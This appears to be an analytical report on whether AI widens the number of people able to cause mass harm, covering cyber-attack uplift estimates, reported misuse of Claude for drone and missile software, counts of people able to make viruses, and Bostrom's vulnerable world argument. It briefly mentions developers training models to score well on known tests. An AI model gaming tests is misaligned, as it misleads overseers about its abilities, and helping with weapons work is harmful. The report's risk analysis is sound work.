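Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 5 attempts a year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. AI then raises the number of groups to 150 and the attempts per group to 8, so total attempts rise from 500 to 1,200, a volume uplift of 2.4. If the chance of success also rises to 12% and the damage per success to $1.25 million, the expected damage reaches $180 million, or 3.6 times as much. None of the four factors rises by more than 60%, and an experiment that measured only the chance of success would find an uplift of just 1.2.

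Murray and colleagues used models' scores on two tests of hacking ability to estimate the effect of AI. They estimated that the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine kinds of attack, and that all four quantities contributed to the increase. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more, which is some evidence against the common assumption that AI always helps novices most.

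The estimates are very rough, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine cyber security experts estimated the effect for only one kind of attack. For the rest, the researchers used AI models to simulate experts. The models tended to give lower figures than the human experts had for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which were also the quantities the human experts disagreed about most. The tests predate the models that took over company networks in 2026, so the results probably understate what current systems add.

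### Conventional weapons

Anthropic also found six cases in which people used Claude to support work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Two cases involved only buying goods or gathering intelligence. In the other four, users wrote software or specifications for weapons. In one of these, a small freelance team in Russia built a system meant to let a swarm of attack drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested parts of it on real hardware.

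These users already had expertise and equipment. Claude mostly replaced software engineers they would otherwise have hired, which is a substantial saving for a small team but a minor one for a large state. The group in Yemen used several copies of Claude at once to work on guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. One copy wrote code, another reviewed it and a third did research.

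The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests and eventually banned its accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

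## How many people could cause mass harm, and why the number may grow

Many writers on technology and terrorism expect the capacity for mass harm to spread from the few who first had it to many others, until small groups or even individuals can do what once took a state. This diffusion thesis is about how many actors can cause mass harm, so it could be true even if the most powerful actors never became more dangerous.

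Technology spreads for several reasons. Scientists publish what they learn, so others don't have to repeat the research. Prices fall as manufacturers compete and produce in bulk. Designers also build skill into tools. A modern drone, for example, keeps itself level in the wind, while pilots of model aircraft once had to learn to do this themselves. Most of this helps people with peaceful aims, so governments rarely want to stop it.

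The number of people able to cause mass harm can stay almost flat for years and then jump, because an attacker has to complete every step of an attack. Suppose a million people can do all but one step, and only a hundred of them can also do the remaining step. Making the other steps easier adds almost nobody to the hundred, but a tool that does the hard step for its users raises the number to about a million.

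### The history of the idea

The idea that smaller and smaller groups are becoming able to cause more and more destruction is at least fifty years old. Jenkins argued for it in *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War* (1975). He wrote that modern societies had created new targets, such as airliners, supertankers and nuclear plants, and that armies were ordering guided missiles that one soldier could carry and fire with little training. He expected terrorists to get some of these missiles. He predicted that terrorism's toll, then small, would grow within ten to twenty years, but he thought conventional wars would still cause more casualties than all terrorists together.

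Jenkins was right about the targets but mostly wrong about the weapons. The attackers in the Air India bombing ten years later and on 11 September 2001 exploited airliners and needed no advanced weapons. Rebels and terrorists have shot down a few airliners with portable missiles, mostly in war zones, but those missiles have not caused mass harm.

Jenkins also cited an estimate that tens of thousands of people had the technical skill to build a crude atomic bomb from stolen material. But he thought few terrorists wanted to kill thousands of people, because a high death toll rarely helped their cause. No group is known to have built such a bomb since.

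Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the thesis its best-known modern form in an article for *Wired* magazine. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy expected destructive uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, without rare materials or large facilities, and called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He thought a small release might do enormous damage because the products could copy themselves.

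Twenty-five years later, nobody has built the self-copying robots or microscopic machines that worried Joy. Genetics remains a serious concern, but his claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough was too strong even when he made it, because Aum Shinrikyo's trained virologist had already failed to make a working biological weapon. Joy also considered self-copying software a comparatively minor problem that could at worst bring down a network. But NotPetya, a self-copying program, has since come closer to causing mass harm than anything on his list.

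Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized the thesis in a joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science: every eighteen months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. Taken literally, the joke shows how quickly a falling requirement can increase the number of people who meet it. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 1 person in 32,000 scores above 160, or roughly 260,000 people worldwide. If the requirement started at 160, it would fall to 145 after twenty-two and a half years. About 1 person in 740 scores above 145, or 11 million people, which is more than forty times as many. The next 15-point drop would multiply the number by only 17, because growth is proportionally fastest while an ability is rare.

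No such IQ threshold exists, and intelligence cannot replace materials, money or practice. But the same arithmetic applies to any rare ability with a similar distribution, including laboratory skill.

In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum argued that networks, biotechnology and robotics let individuals attack in ways that only states once could, and let many more people take part in defence. To explain which technologies will spread, Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, governments and armies control a technology because it is expensive, secret and difficult to develop. In an open one, anybody can buy and adapt the technology. Cronin thinks that the present revolution became open around 1993, when the United States deliberately shared technologies it had paid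 to develop, and that digital tools are now more like dynamite than nuclear weapons.

In her theory of "lethal empowerment", Cronin predicts that violent groups will adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide and useful for many purposes. These are seldom the newest technologies. She adds that a small group can now recruit fighters, strike at a distance and coordinate complicated systems, all of which once took a national army. The group can do so only on a much smaller scale, however, and the theory is more convincing about how many groups can use violence than about how many people each can kill.

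### Why some weapons spread and others did not

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction, and factories around the world were soon making it. By 1934, bombers had used it in 52 countries. Attacks became more common as the price of dynamite fell, which fits the diffusion thesis but doesn't prove that the lower price caused the increase. Anarchism was also spreading in those decades, as were cheap newspapers that made bombers famous.

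Dynamite gave very many people the ability to kill a few others, but it hardly changed the number who could cause mass harm. Most bombs killed a handful of people or none, and even the 1920 Wall Street bomb, among the deadliest of the period, killed about 40.

The Kalashnikov rifle spread because the Soviet government, which had kept it secret at first, decided to supply it to allies and rebel movements. Other countries copied it, and after that nobody could reverse its spread. It was also cheap and durable, and a recruit could learn to use it quickly. One person with a rifle can kill dozens, but armies and militias have killed vast numbers of people with Kalashnikovs only by arming large numbers of fighters.

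Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although the basic physics has been public for most of the time since 1945. The main obstacle has always been material rather than knowledge. The material is so hard to produce that governments can guard nearly all of it, and Jenkins's tens of thousands of skilled people could not get it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a National Academies conclusion that, to carry out a nuclear attack, terrorists would need a state's complicity, the failure of a state's controls, or the failure of the state itself.

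Drones have spread much more like dynamite. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. If the second half of 2023 had as many attacks as the first, the annual total grew about a hundredfold in three years. These figures don't measure deaths, and no cartel drone attack has come near causing mass harm.

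Cartels can easily buy drones, but they still have to learn to use them in combat, which people learn better in war zones than from manuals. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train as drone pilots, although cartel drone attacks began rising before those reports. Ukraine also reportedly sent the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators, but this made only a modest difference because the group had been building its own drones since 2019.

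Skills that depend on trained people spread slowly, but engineers are now building some of them into software. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using AI that let one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike. If armed groups get such software, each trained pilot will be able to control more weapons, and the groups may need fewer trained pilots.

The technologies that spread were sold legally or supplied by governments, and they came as finished products, so people could use a rifle or a drone without knowing how to make one. Nuclear weapons have no civilian market, and building one requires fissile material that few countries produce.

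In these cases, the weapons that spread widely let one user kill at most dozens of people, while the weapon that can destroy a city stayed with states, perhaps because governments guard the worst weapons most closely. The diffusion thesis predicts that more people will be able to cause mass harm only if some technology is both easy to obtain and destructive enough in one person's hands. Biology is the main candidate, since a disease can spread by itself and laboratories that develop medicines use much of the equipment an attacker would need. But nobody sells a finished biological weapon, so an attacker would still have to make one. Malicious software is easier to obtain and costs nothing to copy, but most of the harm it has done so far is financial.

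### Estimates of the number of capable people

Most attempts to count capable people concern biology. The results range from zero to more than a million, largely because researchers count different things.

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found 585,004 papers with 1,555,661 different author names, of which about 179,765 appeared on five or more papers. He used these counts as a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit some future genetic technique to end civilization, and put them into a formula for how long a civilization survives.

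Sotos calls the count a maximum because some authors publish under more than one name. The count also misses some people, since two people who share a name count as one, and technicians and company scientists may never publish. These errors are much smaller than the overcount from including people who took part in genetic research, perhaps by analysing data or recruiting patients, without evidence that they could make a weapon.

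Sotos's count of 180,000 is much looser than his own definition of a capable actor, which includes only people with the "full stack", meaning that they can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a scale that would end civilization. By this standard, he counts about two people who could do so with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though weapon designs are comparatively well known. An equally strict count for biology would be far below 180,000, and might have been zero when he wrote.

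Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts people with a more specific skill. Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, told the US Congress that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could make most known viruses for which suitable instructions exist. He started with the two million or so people who had earned a relevant doctorate in the previous thirty years. He assumed that one in twenty had some training in the right kind of laboratory work, and that one in twenty of those were skilled enough:

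2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000.

Both fractions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If each were one in ten, the answer would be 20,000, and if each were one in fifty, it would be 800. Esvelt adds that counting capable technicians and students may roughly double the number.

Eleven months later, Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, gave a figure of "perhaps 30,000" for people with doctorates who could do the most straightforward work of this kind. This time he began with about 2,500 American doctorates in virology over twenty years. He assumed that at least three times as many scientists in related fields had the skill, and that the United States trains about a third of the world's total:

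(2,500 + 7,500) × 3 = 30,000.

Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview with Esvelt, gives a figure of "at least 30,000", six times the earlier estimate. The estimate rose because the method changed, not because that many more people learned the skill within a year.

Making a virus is only one step in an attack, so neither estimate counts the people who could carry one out. Esvelt testified that no actor was known to have access to a credible pandemic weapon, because nobody knew of a virus that was likely to start a new pandemic if released. He expected that if researchers identified such a virus and published it, thousands of people would immediately have the knowledge they lacked. A single discovery could therefore add more capable actors than decades of growth in the number of trained biologists.

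| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sotos | 1,560,000 | Names on papers about genetic techniques, 2008 to 2015 |
| Sotos | 180,000 | Names on at least five of those papers |
| Righetti | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | People who could engineer a virus before AI adds to their ability |
| Esvelt, 2022 | 30,000 | People with doctorates who could make the easiest viruses |
| Esvelt, 2021 | More than 5,000 | People with doctorates who could make most known viruses that have suitable instructions |
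| Esvelt, 2021 | 0 | Actors known to have access to a credible pandemic weapon |

The estimates by Righetti and Esvelt overlap when the uncertainty in both is included. They suggest that between several thousand and a few hundred thousand people have the main laboratory skill. They cover only biology, so they leave out people who could cause mass harm through a cyber attack. They also leave out people who could cause mass harm only as part of a team.

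The pool of trained people is growing. Esvelt notes that about 25 people a day earn a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering in the United States alone. In 2022 he predicted that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would be able to start new pandemics on their own. His prediction depends on someone identifying suitable viruses and making the information public, which governments could still prevent.

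### How AI could speed up diffusion

AI can make published knowledge easier to use. A human mentor can answer a plotter's questions and adapt advice to what the plotter has available, but might be an informant. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that AI offers some of that flexibility without the risk of exposure. This could matter because manuals lack that flexibility, and decades of freely available bomb-making manuals never led to a surge in sophisticated attacks.

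The evidence from terrorism is still weak. The same paper cites a September 2025 review by David Wells, who found no public case in which generative AI had given terrorists an ability they would have struggled to get elsewhere. Models have improved a great deal since then, and criminals have used them to carry out cyber attacks they could not have managed alone.

A developer can restrict a new model, but it can't keep the same ability scarce for long, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctorate-level science questions was falling about fortyfold a year. On other tests, the price fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. At the fortyfold rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 60 cents in two. The best new models can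 remain expensive because developers use the savings to build more demanding systems, so falling prices spread older abilities faster than the newest ones.

Developers also lose control over open-weight models once they release them. Epoch AI estimates that these models trail the best restricted models by about four months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

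An example with invented numbers shows how access changes when an open-weight model catches up. Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out a damaging cyber attack, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to complete it alone. Help from a new model raises this to 1 in 100. At first, only the developer can run the model, and its safeguards stop 95% of these people, so 50 get help. Months later, an equally able open-weight model appears without working safeguards, and 40% of the other 950, or 380 people, have the money and skill to run it. Prices then fall until 90% of the 950 can use it.

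| Situation | People who get help | Expected number who could complete the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 1 |
| Restricted model only | 50 | About 1.5 |
| Equal open-weight model | 430 | About 4.9 |
| The same open-weight model at a lower price | 905 | About 9.1 |

The number of people who could complete the attack more than triples when the open-weight model appears, then nearly doubles when the price falls. These increases happen even though the best model in the world is no better at the end of the example than when only its developer could run it.

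The size of the jump depends on how well the developer's safeguards worked. If they had stopped only 10% of the attackers, 900 people would already have had help from the restricted model, and the open-weight model would have added no more than 100. Someone who thinks safeguards are easy to evade has less reason to worry about whether a model is restricted or open-weight, and more reason to worry about building models with this ability at all.

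Test scores may also make open-weight models look closer than they are. Some developers train their models to do well on well-known tests, and a model with the same score may be less reliable in a long attack. The largest open-weight models also need expensive computers, although people can rent these. Still, the gap is short compared with the time hospitals and water companies take to replace old equipment. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the AI Security Institute's range holds, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027.

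### Tacit knowledge

Critics of the diffusion thesis reply that having information is not the same as being able to use it. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) examined five "myths" about synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. One is that the field is removing the need for skill and so making biology easier for terrorists to exploit. Jefferson and colleagues consider these assumptions misleading, but do not claim that there is no threat.

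Their argument rests on tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing. They draw on studies by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel of the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. Both researchers found that the need for such skill was a serious barrier to the spread of these weapons. Vogel also interviewed the scientists behind a well-known 2002 virus experiment. One of its hardest steps depended on craft skill and local experience, and the published instructions did not mention the difficulty.

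Some tacit knowledge is information that an expert could write down but never has. Some is physical skill, such as a steady hand, and some belongs to a team whose members have different training and solve problems together. A lone attacker would have to learn the physical skill through practice and manage without the team.

Jefferson and colleagues support the argument with studies of students and amateurs. Teams in iGEM, an annual competition in which students engineer living cells, usually get a lot of help from senior scientists. One student who had hoped to try both computer modelling and laboratory work dropped the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics. Members of an amateur group in Manchester said it took weeks to learn to measure small amounts of liquid properly.

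These examples show that the work is hard for beginners, but needing a few weeks or months of practice would not stop someone prepared to spend years on an attack. Aum Shinrikyo's failure over five years is better evidence for the critics, because the cult had time, money and a strong motive.

At a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held, scientists compared biology with aircraft manufacturing. Engineers build aircraft from standard parts, but that doesn't enable the public to build and fly one. The comparison works for airliners but not for drones, because drone manufacturers do the difficult work and sell a finished product. A capability can therefore spread further through finished products than through standard parts alone.

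Esvelt answers the critics by arguing that scientists increasingly write step-by-step instructions to make tacit knowledge unnecessary, and that they have broadly succeeded. In his account, other laboratories can typically reproduce an advance in biotechnology after one year and adapt it for other uses after three. Undergraduates and others with moderate skills can reproduce it after five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13.

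That timetable probably exaggerates how fast skills reach people who work alone. It covers only advances that did spread, and students usually have teachers, equipment and prepared materials, which an attacker would have to arrange in secret. Still, the recent laboratory trial with novices gives both sides some support, because many of them managed a task that was supposed to depend on tacit knowledge, but few completed the core tasks.

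Costs may not keep falling either. Esvelt reports that the price of one important input for genetic research fell a thousandfold in the two decades before 2021, but Jefferson and colleagues found in 2014 that it had barely changed since 2008. A long decline can therefore include years when the price hardly falls. Even when materials are cheap, a person still has to be able to use them.

### Whether AI and automated laboratories weaken the barrier

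AI makes up for a lack of some kinds of tacit knowledge better than others. It helps most with information that experts know but have not published in one place, because a model can combine hints from thousands of sources and suggest why an experiment failed. Righetti treats a future "AI lab coach", which could teach specialized skills and help users fix their mistakes, as a separate threshold of danger. A model may also replace part of a team by answering questions from several fields, but it can't give its user the manual skill that comes from practice.

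Laboratory robots could remove the need for hands-on skill altogether. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites experiments in which AI agents planned chemical work, ran robotic equipment and used the results to improve the next attempt. The experiments took place in professional laboratories, where people bought, installed and maintained the machines.

Someone who sends work to an automated laboratory is borrowing its capacity, as is someone who uses an AI model on a company's servers. The laboratory can check who the customer is, inspect the order and refuse it. If it makes these checks, automation may even make dangerous work easier to detect, because a person who once worked alone now leaves a record with a supplier. The barrier to dangerous work would weaken much more if companies sold cheap machines that could complete whole experiments in a private home. The machine would supply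 the skill, as a drone does, and its owner would not need permission for each use.

The need for tacit knowledge protects less against cyber attacks than against biological ones, because a model can do most of the hacking and a novice needs to learn much less. The number of people with dangerous abilities is therefore likely to grow faster in hacking than in biology. Most of those people would still be unable to cause mass harm, because breaking into a network is much easier than using that access to kill a thousand people.

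## Whether many capable people make catastrophe nearly certain

If a million people could each cause mass harm, it may seem inevitable that one of them eventually would. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the best-known form of this argument, continued technological development will at some point give people abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing attacks and at cooperating with one another. The argument depends on how easy such destruction can become, how many capable people would want it, and how long the danger would last.

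### Easy nuclear weapons

Bostrom starts from a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to build one.

Szilard could not have kept such a discovery secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish similar work, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would have made people guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway. No government could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. In the better of his two outcomes, people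 abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, with harsh punishment for anyone who keeps the forbidden materials. In the worse one, societies split into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can build any more of them.

Three premises lead to this result:

1. A technology exists that is both very destructive and easy to use.
2. A small share of people would use it to cause mass destruction. Bostrom's name for those who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves is the "apocalyptic residual".
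3. States cannot reliably find and stop individuals and small groups before they act.

If enough people can use the technology, even a tiny share of them is a large number. Suppose one capable person in a million would attack. If each attack destroys one city and it takes 500 destroyed cities to devastate civilization, about 500 million people would need the weapon before devastation became likely. If one attack is enough, the chance of at least one is 63% with a million capable people and 95% with three million.

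Bostrom makes the same point with examples. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might well survive. If the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilization would probably end within a few years. He does not claim that such a technology exists. He leaves the hypothesis open, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

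### Whether destruction is getting easier

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals and small groups are becoming more destructive. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg found that weapons had become enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as Kalashnikov rifles, and heavier weapons needed large support teams.

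Kelly's claim is harder to refute than it looks. One of the deadliest attacks by a single person, the Daegu railway fire, was arson, which has been possible since antiquity, although the crowded underground trains were modern. Hanson's objection is a good reason to doubt that individuals have steadily become more dangerous, but a weaker reason to dismiss Bostrom's hypothesis, because in the easy-nukes world the same data would have looked flat until the year of the discovery.

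Hanson also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy. A stronger government might prevent some unlikely disasters but cause others, and it may be very hard to weigh these risks against each other.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the possibility more seriously. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive methods that governments could hardly control. Some people argue that if such methods existed, one would already have occurred by chance. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter have arisen by chance, while someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones.

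Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, anyone could start a fire that spread across the planet. He adds that whether a recipe for catastrophe exists depends on circumstances as well as physics. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on how much immunity people already have to it.

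Nielsen also describes an opposite view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without better policing or global governance. He sees a range of positions between the two. His examples show that never having seen a danger is poor evidence against it, but they don't show that the danger is probable, since he invented the planet that burns to illustrate his point. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the chance that a recipe for ruin exists.

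### How long civilization would survive

A person who assumes that the means exist can still ask how long it would take for someone to use them. Sotos built a model to answer this. He defines *E* as the number of actors who can end civilization, and *P* as the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. One actor holds back for a year with probability 1 − *P*. If the actors decide independently, all of them hold back for a year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and for *y* years in a row with probability

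*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

The median survival time is the number of years after which this probability falls to one half. Setting *C*(*y*) to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

*y* = ln 0.5 ÷ (*E* × ln(1 − *P*)) ≈ 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*),

because ln(1 − *P*) is very close to −*P* when *P* is small. The risk reaches 1% much sooner, after about 0.01 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years, or one seventieth of the median.

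| Actors (*E*) | Yearly probability for each (*P*) | Time until the risk reaches 1% | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00035, or about 1 in 2,900 | 14 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 700 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 10 years | 700 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 days | 8 months |

The two actors in the top row are the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, neither may have a probability above 0.00035 of ending it in any given year. Sotos thought that a few new discoveries in biotechnology could quickly raise the number of actors to 10,000. He reached a million by imagining hospitals around the world whose staff engineer viruses every day to treat patients. To keep the total risk over ten years below 1%, each of those people would need a yearly probability below one in a billion,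 which he called "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

The risk depends only on the product of *E* and *P*, so a hundredfold increase in actors leaves it unchanged if each becomes a hundred times less likely to act. If *E* were equal to the 180,000 or so frequent authors that Sotos counted, and *P* were 1 in 10 million, the median would be just under 40 years. This is not a forecast, because most of those authors could not make a weapon.

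Sotos suggests that short survival times could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. If a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing catastrophe, one civilization in 10²⁴ would survive 56,000 years under his formula. For any values above zero, *C*(*y*), the share of civilizations that survive, keeps shrinking towards zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. This result follows from the assumption that the danger never goes away, so it isn't evidence that catastrophe is inevitable.

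### Independence, success and a constant risk

Sotos assumes that the actors decide independently, but violent people imitate one another. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack on a city, the idea would occur to many more people. Attacks would then come in clusters separated by long quiet periods, so a quiet period would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But a failed attack can reduce the danger, because it gives the police and the public a reason to act.

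Sotos also assumes that an attack never fails once an actor starts it. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median survival time would be a hundred times longer. The world would also almost certainly get a warning, because the first attempt would have only a 1% chance of succeeding. Sotos could reply that his strict definition of *E* already excludes actors who can't complete every step, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

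Near-certainty depends most on the assumption that *E* and *P* stay constant. Sotos considers a growing number of actors. If *E* grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that a burst of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years.

The danger could also shrink. Bostrom writes that a vulnerability can close again, for instance if someone develops an affordable protection. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year, as in the two middle rows of the table, and halves every twenty years. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and the chance that catastrophe ever happens is about 3%. If the risk instead stays at 0.1% for ever, the chance is 100%. Sotos doubts that defences could remove the danger for good, because a new kind of attack may appear each time someone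 counters an old one. The dispute over near-certainty is therefore largely about whether protection can keep improving faster than new threats appear.

### Different actors and uncertain motives

Nobody knows the value of *P*. Sotos argues that this uncertainty makes his estimates optimistic, because civilization would survive for less time if *P* varied around an average instead of being the same for everyone.

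Sotos is right if the variation is between the actors themselves and their average is fixed. Take 10,000 actors whose average yearly probability is 1 in 10,000. If they are all alike, the chance that nobody acts in a year is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

If one of them is certain to act and the others never would, the average is the same but the chance of surviving the year is zero. Sotos mentions this case, in which someone learns the necessary skills in order to end civilization. When nobody is very likely to act, how the probability is divided among them makes almost no difference. Ten thousand people with a probability of 1 in 10 million each pose a yearly risk of 0.1%, and so does a group in which one person has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 9,999 would never act.

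Sotos's claim reverses if all the actors have the same *P* but its value is uncertain. The table compares two cases, each with 10,000 actors. In one, *P* is known to be 1 in a million. In the other, there is a 90% chance that *P* is 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is 91 in 10 million, so the average is also 1 in a million.

| | *P* known | *P* uncertain, with the same average |
|---|---|---|
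| Chance of surviving 100 years | 37% | 81% |
| Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 0.005% | 33% |
| Median survival | 70 years | 590 years |

Civilization does better when *P* is uncertain because most of the danger comes from the possibility that *P* is high, and it probably isn't. If *P* is high, catastrophe comes within decades, but it can happen only once, so a very high *P* is little worse than a moderately high one. If *P* is low, civilization lasts for centuries.

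Uncertainty about human motives doesn't make the world safer, but it makes near-certainty of catastrophe harder to defend, because near-certainty requires confidence that those motives are not in the safer part of the range. Averaging the possible values of *P* and putting the average into Sotos's formula exaggerates the long-term risk, though even a 10% chance of ruin within decades is a very serious danger.

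### Why attacks are rarer than the means allow

Evidence about *P* has to come from how people have used the destructive means they already have. The essayist Gwern argues in *Terrorism Is Not Effective* that most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as they can. In a database of more than 19,000 attacks between 1968 and 2004, only 35% injured anyone. Terrorists often prefer elaborate bombings to simpler methods that kill more people. Anders Breivik bought bomb material months before his attacks, but the bomb killed 8 people and his guns killed 69 at Utøya. In South Korea in 1982, a policeman with almost no preparation killed at least 56 people after a quarrel with his girlfriend.

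Gwern concludes that people become terrorists largely for social reasons, such as the company of other members and the excitement of planning something spectacular. An effective campaign would take years of discipline and isolation, which few of them want. More generally, people rarely use their full power to destroy because they would lose everything else they value.

This explains the behaviour of terrorist groups better than that of lone killers, many of whom seem to want a high death toll. Gwern uses these killers to show how much harm an untrained person can do. They have the motive that most terrorists lack, but so far they have had only simple weapons.

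Lone killers also provide a very rough estimate of *P*. Suppose that five billion adults could each kill fifty people by some simple means, and that one of them does so in a typical year. Both the number of adults and the yearly rate are guesses. They give a yearly probability of one in five billion per person, and with a million capable actors the median survival time would be about 3,500 years. At the same rate, the easy-nukes world would lose one city a year. That would be terrible, but it would take centuries to destroy the hundreds of cities Bostrom has in mind.

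The estimate could be too high or too low. Someone who wants to kill fifty people may not want to kill everyone, so the probability of ending civilization could be even lower. But a bomb that was easy to make would also attract extortionists and rebel armies, who gain little from murdering fifty strangers, so there could be many more attacks.

Biological attacks have been even rarer. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience. One explanation they gave is that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and can hardly vaccinate friends without revealing the plan. For nearly every practical goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyber attack is cheaper and more predictable. Olvera adds that AI also makes these alternatives easier to use, so it does not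 yet give an attacker much more reason to choose biology.

Practical drawbacks, such as a weapon spreading out of control, deter only people with practical goals. Someone who wants to end civilization may see that spread as an advantage. In *Consequences of increased ability to kill*, an online debate, one participant says the threat of retaliation can't deter a person who wants as many deaths as possible and does not care about surviving. Another replies that very few people are like this, and suggests finding out what makes them so. Even a partial reduction in their number would lower the chance that one of them has the necessary skill.

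Biological attacks may also be rare more because few people can carry them out than because few want to. Two experts Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans could misuse a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many if private companies are included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working secretly at night.

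The difference affects what we can infer from the absence of attacks. Suppose 10,000 people have had the ability for twenty years and none has started an epidemic. That is 200,000 person-years without an attack. When an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Here, that limit is about 1 in 67,000 per person per year. If only 50 people have had the ability, the limit is about 1 in 333.

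Neither limit is low enough to be reassuring. If each capable person had a 1 in 67,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, a million of them would carry out about 15 attacks a year. The true probability could be thousands of times lower, but the record can't show that, because too few people have had the ability for long enough.

### Ability without discipline

People with dangerous skills may have different motives from the average person. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and so sells the technology he is warning about, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people able to kill on a large scale have so far tended not to want to. He thinks a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. He contrasts this person with a disturbed loner, who might commit a school shooting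 but lacks the patience and skill for anything larger.

One exception is Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician opposed to modern technology who sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly two decades. Amodei also mentions Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks such cases become famous because they are so unusual.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict the claim that ability and murderous intent rarely go together. Amodei answers that if an attack requires high ability, those who succeed will be able people even if the claim is true, and that we don't see the many others who would have attacked if they had known how. He predicts that once AI removes the need for skill, more of them will try, as already happens with crimes that need little skill.

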